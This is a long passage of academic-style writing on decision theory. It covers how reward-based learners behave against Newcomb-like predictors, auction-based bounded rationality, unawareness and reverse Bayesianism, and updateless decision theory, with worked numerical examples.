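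## Learning from experience in Newcomb's problem

A learner can have low regret and still do badly if its environment reacts to its behaviour, as Newcomb's predictor does. Suppose a man who has never heard of decision theory faces the two boxes thousands of times. He keeps a running average of what each choice has paid and usually makes the choice with the higher average, but occasionally tries the other to keep his averages up to date. Whether he ends up taking one box or both depends on what the predictor can see.

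### A predictor who foresees each act

Suppose the predictor forecasts what he will actually do in each round, and she is right 99 per cent of the time, even when he is experimenting. His one-boxing rounds then pay about $990,000 on average and his two-boxing rounds about $11,000. He needs only a few tries of each to notice a difference that large, and he settles on one box.

His averages estimate the expected payoff given each act, which is the quantity that EDT maximises. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, makes the point for Newcomb-like problems in general. He uses the "law of effect" from psychology, the tendency to repeat whatever was followed by a reward, and shows that someone who applies it to a series of similar problems ends up choosing as EDT recommends. The proof is trivial, as he says, but it means that a person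 can arrive at EDT's advice without any opinion about causes or evidence. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found support for this in simulations of Newcomb's problem, where standard learning programs ended up with the choice that maximises expected utility.

### A predictor who knows only the frequency

Now suppose the predictor knows that he takes one box 95 per cent of the time, but can't tell which rounds will be exceptions. In each round she has a 95 per cent chance of filling the opaque box, whatever he does. One-boxing now averages $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000. He notices that taking both pays more, so he does it more often, and the predictor adjusts.

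| How often he takes one box | Average from one box | Average from both | His overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $950,000 | $951,000 | $950,050 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $51,000 | $50,950 |
| Never | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every row, so he never finds a reason in his figures to stop taking both, and he ends up with $1,000 a round.

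EDT wouldn't have saved him, because if he knows the 95 per cent figure, his choice in a particular round gives him no further evidence about the box, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking the two boxes. To stay rich he would have to choose a frequency and stick to it, instead of choosing an act each time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) describe this ambiguity in EDT in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They found two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices, depending on whether the agent treats only its next act or its whole future policy as evidence, but only one way to extend CDT.

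With these prizes the drift would be slow and erratic, because chance variation in how often the box is full shifts the averages by far more than $1,000. At 95 per cent, he would need about four million rounds before the gap was twice its standard error.

Old records can also mislead him in the other direction. Suppose he takes one box 95 per cent of the time for 1,000 rounds and 5 per cent of the time for another 1,000. In each period, two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average. If he pools the two periods, one-boxing averages $905,000 and two-boxing only $96,000, because he did most of his one-boxing while the predictor was filling most of the boxes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled records might lead him to return to one-boxing for a while. But once he keeps to any steady frequency, the new rounds eventually far outnumber the old ones and two-boxing's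 $1,000 advantage reappears.

### Where a learner can settle

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove a general version of this result. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Its standard model has a set of states, a set of acts, a rule for how acts lead from one state to another and a rule for rewards. Bell and colleagues let both rules depend on the learner's policy as well, meaning the probabilities with which it picks its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if p is the learner's probability of taking one box, the expected rewards are:

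One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Overall: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10, although taking both would pay 5 more under any fixed policy.

The learners they study are value-based, which means that they keep an estimate Q(a) of what each act a is worth. In a problem with a single state, like this one, a typical learner that takes a and receives reward r updates its estimate like this:

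new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × r

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the act with the highest estimate, except for a small probability ε of trying something else. A "softmax" learner picks each act with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/temperature). It gradually lowers the temperature, so it increasingly favours the act with the highest estimate.

The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes the act it estimates to be best almost every time, and that if its policy settles down, its estimates approach the true values under that policy. Any policy it settles on must then be ratifiable. Suppose the learner settled on one-boxing. As long as it kept experimenting, its estimates would come to show that taking both boxes yields 5 more. It would then start taking both, so it can't have settled on one-boxing. In this problem it can only settle on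 always taking both boxes, which yields 5, while always one-boxing would yield 10.

A learner that stops experimenting can escape this, because it may never find out that the second box would add anything. Bell and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for such learners, which requires only that the acts a policy actually takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this requirement, so a learner that experiments less can earn twice as much in this problem.

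A policy can also be ratifiable without being the best ratifiable policy. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities as it does. If both pick A they get 2 each, if both pick B they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Always picking B is ratifiable. A learner that settles on B will stay with it, because trying A against an opponent who nearly always picks B earns almost nothing.

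Bell and colleagues think that a predictor who knows only the probabilities of the learner's choices is the more realistic kind when the learner is a computer program. A program can choose at least pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can still work out how likely each choice is.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy make only small changes to what happens, but learners don't always reach one. In Death in Damascus, with survival worth 10, only an even mix of the two cities is ratifiable. An ε-greedy learner never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on any policy. Spending half its days in each city over the long run wouldn't help, because Death knows which city it currently favours. With ε at 0.01, it averages about 0.2 a round, while tossing a fair coin every time would average 5.

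Softmax learners can do better. Bell and colleagues ran them on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy there, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably found it as long as they lowered the temperature slowly enough.

But some problems defeat softmax learners too. Bell and colleagues construct one with three acts in which only an even mix is ratifiable, and whenever the learner comes close to that mix, its latest rewards push it away. They prove that under mild conditions its policy will almost surely never settle. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the same is true of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In their experiments, ε-greedy learners cycled between the three acts, and the cycles kept getting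 longer. An even mix loses 3 a round on average in this game, whereas a player who always chose rock would draw every time.

These learners are stable procedures, as Hedge is, but they break without having to meet a rare problem. They face the problem from the first round, and what they learn from it keeps them from doing well.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

One response is to change what counts as learning well. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object to judging learners by regret, because regret depends on what the untaken act would have paid. They give a version of Newcomb's problem in which one box pays 1/4 + p/2 and both boxes pay p/4 more than that, where p is the probability that the player takes one box. Always taking one box earns 0.75 a round, and always taking both earns 0.25. Regret is p²/4, which is 0.25 for the first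 player and zero for the second, so a learner that had to minimise regret would have to take both boxes every time and earn less.

Their own criterion uses only rewards that the agent actually receives, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis, in their sense, is a rule that recommends an act in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent also announces an estimate of what it will earn. It has to meet two requirements:

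- In the long run, its average estimate must not be higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

So the agent may ignore an attractive promise only if it has gone on checking and the promise has gone on failing.

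Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has an account, and in each round it bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. All the hypotheses also receive small allowances. The total handed out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so none is shut out for ever.

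With a perfect predictor and the usual prizes divided by $1,001,000, taking one box pays 0.999 and taking both pays 0.001. One hypothesis recommends one box and promises 0.999, while another recommends both and promises 1. Once both can afford their full bids, the two-boxing hypothesis wins a round, pays 1 and collects 0.001, which leaves it almost nothing to bid with. The one-boxing hypothesis wins the rounds that follow and gets back exactly what it pays. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the first hypothesis on the list receives an allowance of 1/n in round n. If that is the two-boxing hypothesis and it wins round 1,000, it can't afford to win again until about round 2,700, and then not until about round 7,400. The agent never stops trying both boxes entirely, but it takes one box in nearly every round.

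The promises are needed because a learner that compares only average rewards can be misled by the timing of its tests. Suppose the learner is offered the numbers 0.3 and 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds, and receives whichever number it picks. One rule always picks the larger number. A worse rule picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the larger number if neither is above 0.5. If the learner tests the good rule only in odd rounds and the bad one only in even rounds, the good rule averages 0.5 and the bad one 0.6. With promises, the good rule can promise 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and always deliver those rewards.

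### What the auction guarantees

The auction runs on an ordinary computer and takes only slightly longer than the hypotheses. It can't be as fast as they are, for the same reason that Putnam's learner can't be universal. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses on its list, and the list included every rule of that speed, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, because it would never do what the hypothesis recommends.

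The main guarantee is that if an option always pays at least L when the agent takes it, and the agent can identify that option quickly enough, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least L. An agent that repeatedly faces a perfect predictor learns to take one box, because doing so pays the million every time. It would also learn to turn down the two-box sale that traps CDT agents, because declining never costs anything. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally make the same choices as EDT in such cases, although they don't calculate expected utilities.

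Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the usual regret-minimising learners. But they can learn to defect instead. The theorem allows almost any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could secure by itself, so the criterion doesn't determine whether they will cooperate.

Whether the agent sides with EDT also depends on the predictor. Another of the theorems shows that when an option has random payoffs, the agent will in the long run average at least as much as that option does. Suppose the predictor looks only at how often the agent has taken one box so far, and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to that frequency. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more on average than taking one in every round. The agent can meet the guarantee only by taking both almost always, and it becomes poor in the same way as the man with his running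 averages.

### Learners that score whole policies

A learner could avoid this by estimating what each policy earns instead of each act. Over the two periods of 1,000 rounds described earlier, taking one box 95 per cent of the time earned $950,050 a round and doing so 5 per cent of the time earned $50,950, so the learner could easily tell which policy was better. Bell and colleagues mention this approach and say it remains to be seen how practical it is.

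Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that works this way. When it can't assign probabilities to some set of possibilities, it scores each policy by the worst of them and picks the policy with the best score. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If p is the probability of taking one box and the predictor's accuracy is A, a policy earns on average:

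10 × [p(2A − 1) + (1 − A)] + (1 − p)

The agent's average payoff rises with p, its probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy A is above 0.55, and the agent does switch to one box at that threshold. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, always taking one box earns an average of $9, while always taking both earns $2.

That is the right answer for someone who wants the money, but the agent didn't learn it. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, and they say that there was nothing left to learn. The result shows that an agent can act well once it knows that someone is predicting its policy, but not how it could find this out from its rewards, which is a harder problem.

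Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, place the auction in a family of learning programs that work as markets. They propose a more general market in which bidders trade parts of a situation, so that no bidder has to value the whole. They aim to make learning more efficient, and their proposal does not resolve the question about predictors.

### What the trials measure

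Experience may seem to favour one-boxers, at least when the predictor can foresee individual acts. A two-boxer can reply that those trials were badly designed, because the predictor gives full boxes to people who are about to take one box. Greene compared testing decision theories to testing drugs, and a good drug trial assigns treatments at random. If the learner tosses a coin in each round to decide what to take, and the predictor can't foresee the result, his records will show that the second box adds $1,000, as CDT implies.

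A one-boxer can answer that this experiment measures how people do when nobody can foresee their choices, whereas Newcomb's predictor can foresee the choice of the person facing it. If the predictor can also foresee the coin, the same experiment favours taking one box by a huge margin.

Each side can therefore name a trial that supports it. They agree about how every one of these trials would turn out, but disagree about which trial resembles the choice in question. More rounds won't settle that, so the dispute becomes one about how to design the experiment. Experience can still show people which habit will make them richer with a particular predictor, provided that they keep to each habit long enough for her to respond.

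This is useful outside philosophy. Bell and colleagues describe a company that tests self-driving cars by randomly choosing whether they drive carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both, and careful driving gets better results. Once thousands of the cars are on the road and people know that they always give way, other drivers cut in front of them, which slows their journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The test correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, but not the effect of being known for it, which is what the company needed to know.

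Some environments respond to the learning itself. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that runs a copy of the learner to see what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The learner gets 1 if it does the same thing as the copy and −1 if its rewards have changed its behaviour.

This gives committed two-boxers little reason to change their minds, since they already accept that one-boxers end up richer. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that CDT gives the correct answer in every scenario once the problem is analysed in concrete terms. He also argues that nearly perfect prediction would require accurately simulating the participant's thoughts, which nobody can currently do. If he is right, human learners are more likely to meet a predictor who knows their general habits than one who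 foresees each of their experiments.

### Choices that can't be repeated

Someone who meets the predictor only once has no averages to rely on. She can use other people's trials or smaller bets of her own, but she has to decide which of them are similar enough to her case, which again raises the question of what this predictor can see. The guarantees don't help her either, because they concern long-run averages. Oesterheld and colleagues state that their agent learns to bet sensibly and may not do so at first.

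Fatal mistakes are a worse problem for learning, because the people who make them can't use or report what they learned. A hitchhiker whom the driver leaves to die in the desert is one example. The auction would be dangerous here, since the agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, even if following the recommendation once would kill the agent.

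Aryal and colleagues ran a test that comes close to this. A learner chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, an ordinary learner that initially believed only 1 per cent were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs. Their worst-case agent and an ordinary learner that started with the correct figure each did so in 4 per cent. When nearly all worlds were safe, the worst-case agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for the ordinary learner. Which agent did better depended on what each had assumed before its first pull.

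## Situations that were not on the list

At worst, the learner at the slot machines underestimated the chance of a huge loss. People also face dangers that never occurred to them, and being careful about the possibilities they listed may not help. Even Hedge's guarantee of low regret covers only the options on its list.

### Looking before you leap

Leonard Savage, whose theory lets agents supply their own probabilities, admitted that it could directly cover little of life. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) contrasts two proverbs. Looking before you leap means listing every act and every possible state in advance and picking a complete plan, while crossing each bridge when you come to it means leaving later problems until they arise. At the extreme, looking before you leap would mean choosing a single policy for the rest of your life, down to the smallest detail. Savage called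 this "utterly ridiculous", because no one could come close to doing it. He thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

Savage's solution was to apply the theory only to a small world, a problem simple enough for someone to consider every possibility beforehand. *Making decisions in large worlds* contrasts this with a large world, where some problems can't be dealt with until they arise. Savage had no general rule for picking a suitable small world and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience.

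In Savage's best-known small world, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the omelette. You must either use a sixth egg now or waste it. The outcomes below are Savage's, with probabilities and utilities added for illustration.

| | Sixth egg good (0.9) | Sixth egg rotten (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | No omelette, five good eggs wasted: −10 |
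| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted: 6 | Five-egg omelette: 8 |

The bowl has an expected utility of 8, the saucer 8.8 and throwing the egg away 6.2, so you should use the saucer.

Now suppose that the five eggs came from a tested flock and the sixth came from a neighbour's hens. It might carry salmonella, which you can't see or smell, and you like your omelettes runny. Let the illness be worth −500, and suppose that 1 per cent of such eggs look fine but would make you ill. That leaves 89 per cent good and 10 per cent rotten:

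EU(saucer) = 0.89 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.01 × (−500) = 3.71

EU(throw away) = 0.89 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.01 × 8 = 6.22

The bowl is worth only 2.9, so you should throw the egg away. The same is true whenever the chance of salmonella is above about half a per cent. The original calculation contained no mistake, and the preferences behind it were consistent. It still led to a bad choice, because inspecting an egg in a saucer doesn't protect against salmonella.

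Savage recognised that people might not know what their acts would lead to. If you aren't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, he says, you should divide each state in two, according to the answer. This method can handle a risk such as salmonella only once somebody has thought of it, though Savage thought it obvious that the method would always work.

### Consistent bets and wrong probabilities

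Savage also found a less obvious way a small world can mislead. Each outcome in its table is really another gamble, even though it looks definite. In his example, Jones is thinking of buying a convertible, which will be worth much more to him if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm.

Suppose Jones thinks the holiday is 50 per cent likely, and that winning a convertible is worth 30 to him if he gets the holiday and 10 if he doesn't. A ticket that wins the car only if he gets the holiday is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to him. A ticket that wins it only if he doesn't is worth 5. Someone who treated the car as a prize of fixed value would conclude that Jones considers the holiday three times as likely as not. In general, if B is an event and h − g is how much better the prize is than no prize, the probability that seems to lie behind his bets is:

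Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

For Jones, this gives 0.5 × 30 / 20, or 0.75, although he really believes the probability is 0.5. His bets are consistent, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal the problem. Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled like this in practice, but he couldn't find a usable test for it and took that as a reason for caution.

### Binmore's reading

Bayesians hold that a rational person assigns probabilities to everything relevant and updates them by conditioning on new evidence. Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that many Bayesians now apply Savage's theory everywhere and have forgotten why he restricted it.

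On Binmore's reading, Savage's agent begins by imagining each course that events might take and judging by instinct what she would believe at the end of it. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. Only then can she work out a single set of starting probabilities that would produce them all, and updating just saves her from having to remember each answer. Savage revised his own judgements in this way when his choices in Maurice Allais's lottery example turned out to be inconsistent.

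Nobody can finish this process in a large world. If something happens that the agent never thought through, she didn't choose her old probabilities with it in mind, and Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to think again. Thinking harder beforehand doesn't always solve this. Nobody would say that Isaac Newton should have considered whether speeds close to that of light add up in the ordinary way. Consistency also isn't the only virtue. Physicists still use quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own area.

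Savage called planning a whole life "ridiculous", but he still thought that looking before you leap was the right principle to study. Binmore goes further and concludes that updating by conditional probability is not always the rational way to learn. This seems right for anyone whose list of possibilities was incomplete, because conditional probability can only redistribute belief among possibilities already on the list.

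### The catch-all state

A Bayesian can reply that the agent can always complete the list by adding one more state, "something I haven't thought of", and giving it whatever probability seems sensible. Every surprise then falls under a state she had allowed for.

This takes care of the probabilities, but each act also needs a utility in the new state. Suppose you had never heard of salmonella and gave the catch-all a probability of 0.01, again taken from the good eggs. Let u be the utility of using the saucer if the surprise happens, and v that of throwing the egg away:

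EU(saucer) = 8.71 + 0.01u

EU(throw away) = 6.14 + 0.01v

Throwing the egg away is the better choice only if v exceeds u by more than 257. If the surprise is salmonella, v exceeds u by 508. But the surprise might instead be that the neighbour sees the egg in the bin and never speaks to you again, which would count against throwing it away. You can't work out v − u without knowing what the surprise is, and if you knew that, you wouldn't need the catch-all.

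*Cluelessness*, a forum post on decisions with partly unknown consequences, argues that not knowing whether an act's unknown advantages outweigh its unknown disadvantages doesn't mean they cancel out exactly. Learning of one new consequence may also change what you expect of those you still don't know about, and so upset any balance.

Experience can help a little. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people learn to recognise situations in which they have probably overlooked something, even though they can't tell what. A cook who has often had nasty surprises with unfamiliar ingredients could reasonably give v − u a positive value. But this estimate depends on the next surprise being like earlier ones.

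Binmore has a different proposal for someone who has just had a surprise. She keeps her old probabilities for the old events and gives each new event a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the probability of the largest old event that lies wholly inside the new one, and the upper limit is that of the smallest old event that contains it. Binmore then takes an average of the two. If "good" in the kitchen only meant that the egg looks and smells fine, an egg with salmonella is a kind of good egg, so its limits are 0 and 0.9. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.45, which is absurdly high. The geometric average, which Binmore prefers, is the square root of 0 × 0.9, or zero. Neither average helps her decide about the egg, though the limits do show how little she can infer from her old probabilities.

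### What it means to be unaware

Someone is unaware of a possibility when she doesn't have it in mind, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, notes that someone who gives an event zero probability would bet everything she owns that it won't happen. Someone who is unaware of the event has no view about whether it will happen, so she wouldn't think of making the bet.

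Steele and Stefánsson count you as aware of a possibility if you could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Unawareness therefore includes both ideas that nobody has had yet and things you have forgotten.

Unawareness can do serious harm. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of the hospitals that French doctors ran in Panama during the first attempt to build the canal. The doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever among the patients. The doctors knew about both mosquitoes and yellow fever but didn't connect them.

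A decision can also turn out well even when the person making it has overlooked something important. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who has to decide whether to release a moth that might eat an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, not whether it might become a pest itself. The example is based on a real case in Australia in the 1920s, in which the moth destroyed the cactus. Some other introduced species did great damage. Similarly, when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people in charge didn't know that hydropower affects the climate less than coal, which is one of the best reasons for preferring it.

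Unforeseen situations therefore only partly support the strong claim that every procedure will eventually break. They arise without any opponent who studies the procedure, and an agent that has lasted 300 periods may not have met such a situation yet. But many surprises don't make the act that the procedure chose any worse.

### Reverse Bayesianism

An agent who becomes aware of something new has to fit it in with what she already believed. Karni and Vierø build states out of acts and consequences, so that each state specifies which consequence each act would lead to. Two acts and two consequences give 2 × 2 = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. If she discovers a third act instead, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because each old state splits into two.

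Ordinary Bayesian learning rules states out. Karni and Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism" brings them in, and does so without changing the relative probabilities of the old ones. If s and t are any two states that the agent already thought possible:

new P(s) / new P(t) = old P(s) / old P(t)

When an old state has split, its new probability is the sum of its parts' probabilities. For the discovery of new consequences, Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on the agent's preferences. She must maximise expected utility before and after the discovery, and keep the same ranking of lotteries over the old consequences. She must also keep the same preference between any two acts that differ only in the old states.

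In the kitchen, a good egg was nine times as likely as a rotten one. If you now add an egg with salmonella as a new state and give it a probability of 0.01, the other 0.99 divides nine to one, into 0.891 for good and 0.099 for rotten. If you give it 0.002, they get 0.8982 and 0.0998. At 0.01 you should throw the egg away, but at 0.002 you should still use the saucer. The rule puts no limit on how probable the new state should be, so it can leave the decision open.

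A catch-all state doesn't change this. Schipper imagines an urn from which you expect to draw a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4 and one of some new colour with probability 1/4. You then draw a green ball. In his example, red and blue keep their probabilities, green gets 1/16 and the colours still unseen get 3/16, but any other division of that last quarter would also satisfy the rule.

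### Whether the old ratios deserve to survive

It is also unclear why the agent should rely so heavily on the old ratios. As Schipper says, the agent formed them from a list that has just turned out to be defective. The rule is plausible when the discovery doesn't affect how the old possibilities compare, but some discoveries do affect this.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson use the example of a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. You think a German film is twice as likely as a French one. Then it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult to follow. At first this seems to give you no reason to change the ratio.

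But suppose you have always known that the cinema shows films only for beginners, and never connected this with difficulty. You think half of the French films on offer are easy and an eighth of the German ones are. French now gets a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and German 2/3 × 1/8 = 1/12, so a French film is twice as likely as a German one. Your probabilities have changed, although you learned nothing new about the cinema, because you thought of a distinction that makes an old fact relevant.

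Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule is sound for the limited cases its defenders consider but isn't a general requirement of rationality. They also argue that becoming aware of something can change what the old possibilities mean to you. In the egg example, the first salmonella calculation took the whole 1 per cent from the good eggs, which left 89 per cent good and 10 per cent rotten. This kept the old ratio if "good" had meant "looks and smells fine", because the salmonella eggs still counted as good, but it broke the rule if "good" had meant "safe to eat". Before you had heard of salmonella, you had no reason to choose between these meanings.

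Defenders of the rule have since loosened it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper lets the agent doubt her own probabilities. The agent considers several sets of probabilities, gives each a weight and acts on the set with the greatest weight. Suppose one set has a weight of 99 per cent and another has 1 per cent. After a discovery, the first set might have a hundred possible revisions, each with a weight of 0.99 per cent, while the second has only one, with a weight of 1 per cent. The agent then acts on the revision of the second set, although she followed the rule throughout. Even slight doubt can therefore overturn the old ratios if she acts on a single set instead of averaging them.

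### A policy that leaves something out

UDT is the theory most exposed to unawareness, because its agent fixes a policy before observing anything. Counterfactual mugging is the standard illustration of its appeal. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. He tells you that it landed tails and asks for the money.

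Paying gains you nothing at this point, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

That figure assumes that whoever asks for the money is honest. Suppose the agent never considered that someone might pretend to be Omega, say that the coin landed tails, and collect $100. If 99 out of 100 people who approach her are cheats, paying loses her an average of 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $4,950 = $49.50 each time. A UDT agent who had considered cheats would have included them in the calculation and refused to pay. One who fixed her policy without considering them has to keep paying even after she realises what is happening.

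She might avoid this by waiting until she has thought of everything, but waiting can put her at a disadvantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if she does so first. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises the concern that early advanced AI systems could be under the same pressure to commit themselves while they still know little about the agents they face.

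### Open-minded updatelessness

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent who becomes aware of something new should ask which probabilities she ought to have started with, then follow the policy that would have been best by those probabilities, as far as her earlier acts still allow. A "closed-minded" agent keeps to her original policy. Sometimes she has no policy to keep to, for example if she discovers a rule that makes her planned act impossible.

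The post's main example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Suppose her payoffs are as follows.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice drives on | 4 | −8 |
| Alice swerves | 3 | 1 |

A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that Alice will drive on no matter what he does, and drives on otherwise. So Alice plans to always drive on, and expects to get 4. To her surprise, her opponent drives on too. It occurs to her only now that he might be reckless, meaning that he never swerves.

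A closed-minded Alice crashes into a reckless opponent, but an open-minded Alice asks what probability, p, she should have assigned before the game to facing one. Always driving on would have been worth 4(1 − p) − 8p = 4 − 12p. Planning to swerve if he drives on would have been worth 1, because either kind of opponent would then drive on. So she swerves if p is above 1/4.

She has now taken reckless drivers into account, but she is still updateless, because she doesn't count what her opponent has just done as evidence about him. If she decides that p should have been 0.1, driving on was the better policy, with a value of 2.8, and she drives on even though she can now see that she will crash.

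A normal opponent can exploit this repair. Suppose Alice would settle on a p of 0.5. Her opponent can predict that if he drives on, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve. So he drives on, and she gets 1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 4.

Alice could also adopt a rule never to change her policy when doing so would let someone exploit her. But then she has to drive on in this game, which is worth −2 by her revised probabilities, when swerving is worth 1. No version of the theory can always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that she now thinks was best from the start. *Open-minded updatelessness* favours accepting the exploitation. That seems reasonable if reckless drivers are common and people who can manipulate her awareness are rare. If many opponents can predict her, she may do better by refusing to reconsider, and the post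 leaves open when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded.

### Paying for the same toss every week

A UDT agent can also have trouble with possibilities that she did think of. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* imagines that Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, he would have paid her $10,000 each week he predicted she would pay. By her original probabilities, the hundredth payment is as worthwhile as the first, so she keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks, she has paid $10,000 because the coin could have landed heads, even though she knows it landed tails.

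Someone who liked the first bargain might accept this. The post's deeper complaint is that UDT can prevent an agent from learning. A realistic agent has to find out what kind of world it lives in, so it must start by taking many possibilities seriously. One of these might be Lizard World, where lizards give $1,000,000 to anyone whose policy is to refuse offers like Omega's. Suppose the agent at first gives this a probability of 1 per cent. Judged in advance, refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, while paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. So the agent refuses Omega, and goes on refusing long after it has become certain that there are no lizards. UDT recommends paying only if no such possibility in the agent's starting beliefs outweighs the bargain.

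The post considers letting the agent's evidence count only after a delay. Each week, she picks the policy that looks best given what she knew at some earlier time, which keeps moving forward. If the result of a toss takes 50 weeks to count, she pays Omega for 50 weeks and then stops. If Omega used a new coin every week, she could keep paying, because the latest result would not count yet. The lizards would also eventually drop out of her calculations.

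But stopping is a mistake by the probabilities she started with, since each further week was worth $4,950. She therefore has a reason at the outset to bind herself to pay for ever, and UDT was supposed to remove this kind of instability. The post replies that nobody had proved that UDT agents would always choose to remain UDT agents, and that a good reason according to one's starting beliefs may not be a good reason. People are often unsure which starting beliefs they should have, and can learn more about that too. This is a fair reply, but it means an agent can't settle everything in advance. She also needs a way to decide when she should stop following her starting beliefs, and the post doesn't claim to have found the right one.

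### Options that nobody can rank

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws a more radical conclusion about people who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the distant future. They can describe many consequences of their acts only coarsely, and are unaware of many others. DiGiovanni's "unawareness-inclusive expected value" allows for this by using a range of values instead of a single number.

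Suppose the consequences you understand make charity A better than charity B by 5. There is also a 10 per cent chance that one of them contributes to "a large political change". Depending on the details, this could favour either charity by up to 200, and you have no good reason to prefer one set of details to another. Since 10 per cent of 200 is 20, A's overall advantage could be anywhere from −15 to 25. You can't say that A is better, that B is better, or that they are equally good. If they were equally good, a bonus of 1 for A would make A better, but it only moves the range to between −14 and 26.

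According to *Cluelessness*, our grasp of the total consequences is this coarse for any pair of actions. The post also denies that we should always force ourselves to make a best guess. It concludes that impartial concern for everyone doesn't justify preferring any action to any other.

One commenter on the post isn't troubled by this, because he thinks rational people should have precise probabilities, which would produce a single number. That makes the charities comparable, but it doesn't help anyone choose the number. Someone with no reason to pick 3 instead of −3 would be choosing between the charities arbitrarily.

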